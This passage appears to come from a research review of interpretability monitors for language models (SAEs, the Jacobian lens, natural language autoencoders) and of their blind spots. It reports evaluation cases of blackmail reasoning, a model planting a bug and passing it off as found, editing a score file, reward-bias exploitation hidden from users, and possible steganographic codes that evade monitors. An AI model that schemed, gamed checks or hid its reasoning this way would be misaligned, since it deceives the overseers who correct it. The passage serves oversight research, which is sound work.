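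Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They tested whether a researcher who uses validation data to pick the best method for each task would get better results by adding SAE detectors to the existing options. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE detector scored best on validation data for 14 of the tasks, and adding SAE detectors slightly lowered average performance. Adding them gave no improvement on average when training data was scarce or unbalanced, and they showed no advantage in a direct comparison when some training labels were wrong. SAE detectors also often did worse on the eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, such as by being in another language.

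Some earlier studies found an advantage for SAEs, which seems partly due to the choice of baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE detectors use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, the detectors' win rate against final-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the probes could also use the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a 2025 study favouring SAEs also used final-token probes as its baseline, but caution that the studies differ in other ways.

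Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes what these experiments show about SAEs. He argues that a detector built on even a perfect dictionary might do worse than a probe, because a detector limited to a few clean concepts need not generalise better than one that uses the whole activation. He adds that harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. Smith and colleagues accept that this is possible. The objection is a good one for the results from detectors with 20 features, but it doesn't explain the result for the rebuilt activation, where the probe could use everything the SAE had kept.

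### Why a list of features does not relate them

Even a complete dictionary with accurate labels would leave out the roles that concepts play, because it reconstructs the internal state as a sum of concepts, and the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. The labels "user", "grader" and "deception" would fit both a model that plans to deceive the grader and one that suspects the user of deceiving the grader.

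Some features capture quite specific situations, but there are far too many combinations for a dictionary to have a separate feature for each. With 1,000 possible actors, 1,000 possible targets and 100 relations between them, there would be 100 million combinations, several hundred times the number of features in a dictionary of 262,144. Most combinations would also be too rare for an SAE to learn.

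Labels can also hide differences in what features do. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". (They took the features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE.) Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

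They found the same pattern among features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's blackmail test, strengthening one of these features led the model to blackmail. Strengthening the others, which fed into features for discussing desperation, had no effect. An overseer who saw only the labels could not have told which feature would lead to blackmail.

Information about what a feature feeds into helps somewhat. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to pick out the influential feature in ten groups of similar ones, where a score of 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the examples that activate each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the features it connects to. Ten groups is a small sample, and the better score is still far from perfect.

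### Finding concepts nobody thought to probe for

Defenders of SAEs reply to the comparisons above that dictionaries are mainly useful for discovery, because a reader can look through the active features and notice something that nobody had trained a probe to detect. Neel Nanda, who co-authored both sets of negative results, wrote in his exchange with Marks that most of the appealing applications of SAEs involve discovery and generating hypotheses.

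In the DeepMind project, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have done well by relying on punctuation. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before running their comparison, and they doubt they would have noticed the flaw using linear probes alone. The correction probably helped the probes as well, so the published gap may understate the SAE's value.

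Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text led them to suspect errors in a standard grammar dataset, and a panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. They then found that an ordinary probe could have revealed the same problem. Still, the probe would have helped only a researcher who already had a reason to look, while the SAE came with labelled features to browse. SAEs have also helped researchers audit models with planted objectives.

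Marks thinks that unexpected discoveries account for only about 35% of the value of interpretability. He puts more weight on cases where an overseer knows what to look for but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, the overseer may want to distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks the human believes. The two models give the same answers whenever the human is right, and when the human is wrong, the person labelling examples may not know it. A probe trained on those labels could therefore learn to track either belief. A person reading SAE features might be able to tell them apart, if the dictionary has a feature for each and the labels are accurate.

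Der, Kamath and Thompson describe how Anthropic's researchers combine the two approaches. They find transcripts with worrying behaviour, look for the features that are active there, and sometimes use those features as probes on other transcripts. A dictionary with gaps can still be useful for finding features, because one informative feature is enough to start an investigation. But when a feature is used as a monitor, any case of the behaviour where it doesn't fire goes undetected.

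## Lists of words the model is disposed to say

A language model's last step converts internal numbers into words. Researchers can apply that step, or a modified version of it, to activations from earlier layers. The overseer then reads a ranked list of words from the model's own vocabulary, unlike the labels on SAE features, which come from outside the model.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

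At the end of a forward pass, the model rescales the final list of numbers for a token and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W_U. This produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, the older method, does the same with an activation h from an earlier layer:

scores = W_U · norm(h)

The logit lens treats the layers after the one it reads as if they did nothing. That is a fair approximation near the end of the network. In earlier layers, the model encodes the same concepts along different directions, so the list becomes noise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) gives the example of a question that a model answers with "red" after first working out "Mars". The logit lens lists both words in the later layers, but in roughly the first 58% of the network it lists fragments such as "vah"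 and "valea".

Their Jacobian lens (J-lens) replaces the assumption with an estimate of what the remaining layers do. Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer l and token t by a tiny amount δ. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final layer's numbers, both at that token and at later tokens t′. If δ is small enough, the effect is close to linear:

change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)] · δ

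The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the effect of each number in the activation on each number in the final layer. It differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

J(l) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) ]

The average runs over all starting tokens t, all tokens t′ from t onward, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, which resemble the text that models learn from in pretraining. This gives one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once for each model. To read an activation, they insert the matrix into the logit lens, convert the scores to probabilities and sort them:

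lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J(l) · h ) )

At the top are the words that the activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, averaged over many contexts.

Averaging over contexts separates the model's general tendency to say a word from how it uses the activation in one particular text, but it can also hide effects that vary between contexts. Suppose a direction raises the score of "refund" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens would not list "refund", even though the direction changes the word's score in every context.

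An overseer can already read the model's output, so the useful part of a lens's list is the intermediate steps. A lens fitted to predict the output can hide them. The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer to predict the output as accurately as possible. On the Mars question, it listed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, which mostly crowded out the steps before it. The J-lens is the best of the three at finding known intermediate steps, although it is the worst at predicting the next token.

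### What the J-space is

Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that disposes the model to say that token. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, and together the vectors can span the whole residual stream. Defining the J-space as the linear subspace they span would make the term useless, because that subspace would contain every activation.

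Gurnee and colleagues instead define it by sparsity. A point is in the J-space if it is a sum of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

The number of words in a mixture, k, is usually set to 25 or less. The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of k words. With k = 2, a mixture of "spider" and "web" is in the J-space, and so is a mixture of "legs" and "eight", but their sum generally is not. A true subspace would contain the sum. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, which an algorithm finds approximately. The rest of the activation counts as outside the J-space.

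The J-space has no fixed boundary, because what falls outside it depends on k and on the vocabulary. This matters when someone claims that a kind of thinking happens "in" it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, with no dedicated part of the network.

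The J-space component is small. In the layers where the lists make sense, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical token, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues also extracted vectors for single concepts by asking the model to talk about each one, and even for these, only 6% to 7% of the variance is in the J-space.

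An overseer who reads the top 25 entries may also be reading about only one or two things. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read so far were present at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list switched from eight animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared after one colour word. Dehaene and colleagues suspect that the method inflates the count, since several words often describe aspects of one object or scene.

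### The unspoken spider

A small share of the variance could still play a large part in how the model reaches an answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8", which requires identifying the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers.

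To find out whether the model uses it, they exchanged "spider" for "ant". They measured how much of each word's vector the activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation alone:

h → h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

Here V holds the two vectors side by side, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse (used to compute the amounts c), and σ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edit would subtract 4 units of "spider" and add 4 of "ant". After this edit at every token, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

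Across 50 prompts with one hidden step each, such swaps produced the matching answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out the number. This is evidence against the objection that the swaps work only because the "spider" vector contains some "8".

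The strongest evidence that this reasoning passes through the J-space comes from a variation on 90 prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of cases, though it held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, while swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when they also held the J-space amounts fixed, so that later layers could not write the new concept back in.

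These prompts suit the method, though, because every hidden step in the 50-prompt set has a single-token name and the researchers knew each step in advance. In another test, they swapped one item for another across questions about countries, months, animals and number words. Swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps of number words never succeeded. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that the vectors for number words don't match. Either way, an overseer can't rely on the lens to show small numbers.

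### What the model loses when its top words go

To see what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed part of it. They found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, over a band of layers, and deleted the activation's component along each. They kept the vectors for any of the ten most likely next tokens, because deleting those would have stopped the model from giving an answer it had already reached. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

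Sonnet 4.5 normally scored close to the maximum on the two-step questions, but heavy ablation of the J-lens vectors reduced its score to near zero. Ablation had far less effect on most next-token predictions in ordinary text. The predictions that did change substantially usually depended on something the model had inferred about the passage as a whole, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the vectors, the model still wrote fluently, but its continuation was more generic.

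A set of fourteen tasks gave the following picture:

| Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even when heavy | multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammaticality |
| Falls well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 | two-step questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets, trivia questions with free answers |
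| Depends on written steps | school maths problems: much more robust with written reasoning than without |

The maths result supports combining monitors. A model that writes out its steps relies less on holding them internally, so a transcript monitor may catch some of what the J-lens misses, and vice versa.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this experiment by describing it as "deleting the J-space entirely". The procedure deletes ten vectors at a token where about 25 are typically active, spares some of those, and leaves other layers untouched. If the model can still do a task afterwards, it may be using the vectors that remain.

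The results also don't clearly separate habit from deliberation. Performance fell on trivia questions, which seem to require only simple recall, but not on multiple-choice questions about facts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict in advance whether a given task will require the J-space.

### Information the model uses but the lens does not list

More specific experiments show that the lens misses much of the model's fluent processing. In one, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right places, so it was keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lists. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model answered "46" and numbers appeared at twenty positions. They then replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. The answer became "65", but the same edit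 did not move the line break in the continuation task.

Verb tense behaves similarly. With the J-space part of a tense probe removed, a past-tense sentence moved the probe by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The model also continued such passages in the correct tense, so it was using information that the lens did not list.

A word can appear in the list without affecting what the model does. "Spanish" appeared in the lists whenever the model read a Spanish passage, whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish.

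The list therefore depends on the task as well as on what the model represents. Leaving out line length and tense is harmless, and there is some reason to hope that most omissions are too. Gurnee and colleagues compared SAE features with the J-lens vectors and, after setting aside features that merely trigger the next word, found that at most about 15% of the dictionary lay in the J-space. The features outside it were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. But an SAE also misses things, so this comparison can't rule out that something important lies outside both.

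### What the lens reveals about misbehaviour

The case for monitoring the J-space is that harmful plans often need several steps. If a model has to work out that it has leverage over someone, connect that leverage to a threat to itself, and choose a response, those steps should show up as words.

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the lens listed "leverage" and the fragment "black" as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair. When the model read that the company would decommission it, the lens listed "threat" and "survival". Early in the prompt, before the model had written anything, the lens also listed "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues deleted the vectors for about 30 words like these last two and ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180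 runs. So the content in the list was affecting the model's behaviour, although the model still declined to blackmail on ethical grounds in the great majority of runs.

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a software bug, so it decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another case, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored, and the lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

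Researchers selected these case studies, so an overseer can't use them to estimate how often the lens would miss such behaviour. Models that researchers have deliberately trained to have particular aims allow a fairer test. One such model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" near the start of its response. These words were common, but almost absent in a comparison model without that training. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of the problem, which is consistent with the misbehaviour being specific to coding.

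A second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the user asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared for the comparison model, and the logit lens found neither in the misaligned model. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An overseer without that knowledge would have had to notice that they were out of place among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

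The J-lens can also correct misleading SAE labels. One feature fired most strongly on technical prose, such as text about neutron capture and a graph algorithms conference, so an explainer might have labelled it "technical exposition". The J-lens listed "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for the same feature. The feature also responded to hoax papers and to the blackmail test. With it suppressed, the model called that test artificial in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

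### Habits, long names and relations

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. They suggest that a behaviour might become automatic if training reinforces it often enough, and then run without the J-space, as line-breaking does. This is only a possibility, since no experiment has yet followed a harmful behaviour through such a change. It does weaken the argument from necessity, because the ablations show that present models fail at certain tasks without their J-space but don't rule out a model learning another way to get the same result.

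Even deliberate calculation can partly bypass the J-space. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens listed the intermediate results 21, 42 and 49 in the right order. But swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition apparently happened outside the J-space. Dehaene and colleagues recall earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. They suspect a similar gap between the J-space and the processing beneath it, though they say the evidence is still thin.

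At present, telling a model to keep a concept off the list is unreliable and tends to leave other traces. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence while not thinking about something. When the instruction was of the kind "do not think about X", the concept appeared about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. Telling the model that X was irrelevant to the task made the concept appear less often, though not to zero. In a related test on 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the trials in which the model was told to suppress a thought, and "damn" appeared in 82%.

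Concepts without a single-token name are a more immediate problem. The lens has one vector per token, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". In a test on 126 questions whose hidden concepts had names of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on short names but got sharply worse on longer ones. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant without this sharp decline, the template lens, which makes a vector for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's activations just before the word. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. Another variant writes short phrases instead of single words but requires training two more models.

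A longer vocabulary would still leave out relations, as a list of SAE features does, and Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well represent structure that no list can show. The word "fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognised a staged test, when Opus 4.5 recognised forged search results that someone else had planted, and when Opus 4.6 was forging a bug itself. Only the third is misconduct, and an overseer couldn't tell that from the word alone. In the rigged calculator case, the lens listed "hiding" before the tool had returned its wrong result, apparently because the instructions described tool calls as private.

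An automated test gives some idea of how much information word lists lose. An investigator model assessed 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, using the top 25 words from one layer, and a judge scored its answers out of ten. On four of the transcripts it did about as well as an investigator that read NLA texts. On the transcript in which the model gave an even number after a user had asked for an odd one, it scored 4.5 and the NLA reader scored 10. The correct answers came from earlier work with NLAs, which favours the NLA reader. The low score is still informative, because the investigator could not tell from the lens's words "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" whether the model had registered that its answer served a hidden goal, or whether it suspected a test.

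## Paragraphs written from activations

Full sentences can state the relations that a list of words leaves out. In the odd-number case, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) wrote that the model knew even numbers earned a reward and suspected an alignment test. A reader of the J-lens words could only guess this. But a paragraph also contains many more claims than a list of words, and any of them can be false. How far an overseer can trust those claims depends largely on how the NLA was trained.

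### How an NLA learns to write

Both halves of an NLA, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, derive from the model under study, but a plain copy of that model makes a poor verbaliser. Its first layer expects token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that tokens start out as, and an activation from deep in the network doesn't resemble one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried starting from plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They now begin with a warm start, a round of ordinary supervised training on text summaries:

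1. They cut off a passage at a random point and record the activation h at its last token.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the passage up to that point and writes a summary s.
3. The verbaliser learns to produce s from h, and the reconstructor learns to produce h from s.

Opus 4.5's instructions are to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" where the passage stops, and to list the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next. One passage described the arrest of Korean officials in 1519 and broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the dynasty's name needed completing, that a formal historical narrative was moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting, and that quoted dialogue would probably follow.

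Opus never receives the activation, so these summaries are guesses based on the passage. The verbaliser therefore first learns to write what another model would guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' format, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through the rest of training. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

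The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets about a vector. The researchers scale h by a constant and insert it in place of the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt. The verbaliser then generates its text, z, one token at a time, with h as its only information about the conversation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its own activation at the final token into the rebuilt activation, R(z).

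The second stage of training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and over the texts the verbaliser might write for each. Denamganaï points out that training scales both vectors to the same length before comparing them. Only the angle θ between them therefore matters, and for vectors of length 1 the squared error is 2 − 2 cos θ.

The reconstructor learns by regression: each step adjusts its weights so that R(z) moves closer to h. The verbaliser can't learn this way because its output is a series of separate words, which can't change by tiny amounts as a number can. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward:

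r(h, z) = −‖h − R(z)‖²

For the NLAs they released for open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which samples several texts for the same activation and compares their rewards. Suppose four texts receive rewards of −0.20, −0.16, −0.14 and −0.14. The average is −0.16, so training makes the last two texts more likely and the first less likely. A penalty based on KL divergence limits how far the verbaliser's choice of words can drift.

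FVE grows roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

### What the reward leaves out

The loss has no term for whether a text is true, covers everything important, or is readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their FVE rose. The texts are readable because the warm start trained the verbaliser to write summaries and the penalty discourages it from departing from that behaviour.

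The truth of the texts also seems to depend a good deal on the warm start. Denamganaï's review of related work describes an experiment that deliberately started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on implausible statements. Reinforcement learning brought its FVE to 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA with the usual start. But a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA, whose share had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. These figures come from one small model and one judge, but they show that a pair can rebuild activations well from texts that are almost entirely wrong.

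The results for Claude models are more encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks for which they knew what the activation should contain. The texts became more informative on all five as FVE rose during training, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification task. Writing quality declined steadily over the same training, and the share of false claims about the prompt stayed roughly flat, so the average claim did not become more reliable.

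Completeness depends on the space available as well as the reward. Each text must stay under 500 tokens. This limit usefully stops the verbaliser from making reconstruction easy by reproducing a long conversation word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that texts still sometimes quote sentences from the prompt. They suggest that within this limit, describing the model's own processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does, but the loss itself doesn't reward one over the other.

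### Looking for a private code

Two models that train only with each other could develop a code. For instance, an unusual synonym might come to mean that the monitored model suspects a test. The reconstructor would get that information from the text, while a person would read an innocent sentence about something else. Researchers call this steganography.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by rewriting the texts without changing their meaning and checking whether the reconstructor still worked. They paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Making the texts more coherent or cutting them to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but those edits also removed content, such as claims that contradicted each other. The researchers conclude that there is little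 evidence of steganography in these NLAs, though they think enough further training would probably produce it.

Denamganaï expected to find a private dialect in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B but didn't. An outside model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, paraphrased the NLA's texts for 60 conversations. Denamganaï measured the angle by which each paraphrase turned the rebuilt activation, as a fraction of the angle produced by substituting the text for a different conversation. The median paraphrase scored 0.021. Shuffling the words scored 0.152, which Denamganaï attributes to a shared convention about word order. But shuffling an English sentence also destroys much of its ordinary meaning, so a private code isn't needed to explain that result.

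The paraphrase results call for caution because about 5% of the paraphrases scored above 0.25 even though a judge model considered their meaning unchanged, and a reader could not have identified these from the wording. The rewriting model and the NLA also share pretraining, so a convention that both inherited might survive the paraphrase. Finally, a code that the NLA used only for rare content would hardly affect an average over many activations, for the same reason that omitting a rare concept hardly affects FVE.

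### Which claims to believe

To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages of text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each NLA text into separate claims, checked them against the passage, and sorted them by how specific they were. For a passage about Korean history, "the content concerns Joseon dynasty records" is a theme, "the text mentions a figure named Jungjong" names an entity, and an alleged quotation is a detail.

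The advice to read NLA texts for their themes comes from this check, in which themes were accurate more often than details. Most false claims were related to the passage, which makes them harder to notice than random errors.

Claims that recurred across neighbouring texts were also more likely to be true. The researchers tested this by generating texts for the last ten tokens of each passage and counting how often each claim in the final text appeared in the earlier ones. But these texts are not independent. One verbaliser generated them all from activations that share most of their context, so it could make the same wrong guess each time. A reader who trusts only recurring claims will also discard correct ones about things the model represents briefly. In the rigged calculator case, for example, deception first came up in the text for the token where the model gave its answer.

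The third possible check uses the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But the difference was too noisy within individual transcripts for an overseer to identify false claims this way.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and this problem shows how much a reader can learn from themes alone. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user whose message mentioned vodka. The NLA texts referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They then searched the NLA texts from five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Each time, the texts referred to the right language well before the model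 used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such examples. The case is persuasive because this evidence came from outside the NLA, and because the reader needed only one recurring theme, the language, and could ignore the invented details around it.

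All these reliability figures concern claims about the input text. A claim such as "the model sees this variable as a trick to mislead the grader" is about the model's own processing, so it can't be checked against a passage in the input. Such claims could be more or less reliable than claims about the input. The advice to trust themes and repetition is a reasonable starting point for judging them, but nobody has measured how well it works for claims of this kind.

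Asking an activation oracle a direct question does not reliably prevent confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their verbalisers to answer questions and found that rewording a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a response to a request for ways around electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that released oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently false ones when the researchers pressed for specifics. A question also hints at what a plausible answer would look like. An NLA receives no such hint, which is an advantage when its output mentions a subject unprompted.

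### A true account against a near miss

Denamganaï tested how well the reconstructor can tell a true text from a very similar false one. The experiment used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations between users and a chatbot. For each conversation, Denamganaï took one activation near the end and the verbaliser's text about it, then gave the reconstructor a set of candidate texts. Each candidate c received a score for how closely its rebuilt activation matched the real one:

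score(c) = cos(R(c), h)

When the eight rivals were texts about other conversations, the true text outscored them in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model write rivals that each changed a single claim in the true text. One rival changed the topic of the user's question from trademark compliance to copyright compliance and kept every other word the same. A judge model classified only 48% of these edits as changing the meaning (replacing "benefits" with "advantages", for example, does not), and Denamganaï discarded the rest.

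Against the remaining rivals, the true text won 60.2% of comparisons across 35 conversations. With a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is consistent with either no ability to pick out the true text or a fairly useful one. The true text did not clearly win more often against rivals with more errors, and its win rate ranged from 56.4% to 64.4% across rivals with one, two or four false claims. There may be a weak signal, since texts with one mechanically swapped word lost to the original only 48% to 51% of the time. But these results come from a single-author draft about one released NLA, with one random seed.

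Denamganaï's labels also rest on the assumption that the verbaliser's own text is true, although NLA texts often contain false claims. If the original claim was wrong, both claims in the pair were false, and the reconstructor's success rate on such pairs would tend towards 50%. The experiment could therefore understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims.

Geometry helps to explain the near-chance result. The activation rebuilt from a true text is already about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one token turns it by only 1.6 degrees, roughly at right angles to the existing error. For small angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives an approximate new error:

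√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

That is an increase of 0.06 degrees, which matches the average that Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. The false claim raises the loss, 2 − 2 cos θ, by about half a per cent. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. So the reward can favour a false text in familiar wording over a true text in unfamiliar wording.

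The experiment doesn't set an upper bound on what a human monitor could get from the texts, although Denamganaï describes the reconstructor's performance as one. Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser, and that its score uses the real activation, which a person never sees. But a person could read the verbaliser's text. If it contains "trademark" and the rival text contains "copyright", the person can reject the rival at once. The reconstructor's score reduces each text to a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, where changing one word makes little difference.

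Parts of the draft support this objection. Denamganaï notes that the true account and the text the monitor reads are identical in this set-up, and that the bound applies to the information in the text rather than what a particular reader can extract. Even the reconstructor's output may hold more information than the score uses. A small classifier trained on that output separated original texts from cosmetically altered ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the cosine. Nobody has yet tested the classifier on rivals with false claims.

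The result is more informative about training than about human readers. Suppose the verbaliser itself writes "copyright" when the user asked about trademarks. The reward would barely have discouraged the mistake, and a person who sees only the wrong word must check the transcript to correct it. Even the transcript may not settle a claim about what the model intends, and Denamganaï's experiment did not test such claims.

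### Identifying an activation is easier than describing it

The 320 wins against other conversations are less impressive than they look, because picking the right item from 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information. A rough idea of the topic plus the last few words can provide that much.

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed much the same method and tested it on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The warm start used question-answering and token prediction instead of Claude's summaries, and the descriptions were limited to 128 tokens. Chalnev generated a description for each of 1,000 activations, then rebuilt each activation from its description. In 95.7% of cases, the rebuilt activation was closer to its own original than to any of the others. Chalnev cautions that this mostly confirms that the training cycle works, and is little evidence of whether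 the descriptions are good.

In one word problem, Alice gives apples to Bob. The paragraph written from the activation at the word "She" described a girl named Sarah giving away marbles. That description would be enough to find the right activation among 1,000 from unrelated passages, because few of the others would involve a girl giving away countable things. But it would not tell an overseer who gave what to whom.

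Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes on six yes-or-no questions. A probe learned each question from labelled activations, while GPT-5 answered the same question from the description. These are the results for the activation at the final token:

| Question about the text | Probe | Description read by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the gender of the person in the biography? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
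| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The descriptions nearly match the probes on topic and tense but do much worse on gender and sentiment. On language, they were close to chance because Chalnev had trained the verbaliser only on English. Adding other languages to its training raised the score to 78.5%, still well below the probe's. A verbaliser can therefore miss an entire property of the text because its training didn't teach it to mention that property.

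This comparison favours the probes, because they were trained for the specific question, while the verbaliser had to write its 128 tokens without being given it. The comparison is still good evidence of omission, because the probes show that the missing information was in the activation. In a clearer example, Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B short sums and products such as "4 * 7 =" and read the activation just before the answer. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe identified the first digit every time. The descriptions never gave the correct answer in 50 attempts, and mostly named common numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem.

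Chalnev's descriptions were much shorter than those from Anthropic's NLAs, and a larger model with more training would probably do better. But both methods use the same kind of reward, so a high retrieval score doesn't show that the descriptions from either method are true or complete.

### Whether an influence changed the answer

An overseer often needs to know why a model gave an answer. Suppose a user says they prefer option C, and the model chooses C. An NLA text might accurately include both the preference and the choice, but it would read the same whether the user had persuaded the model or the model would have chosen C anyway.

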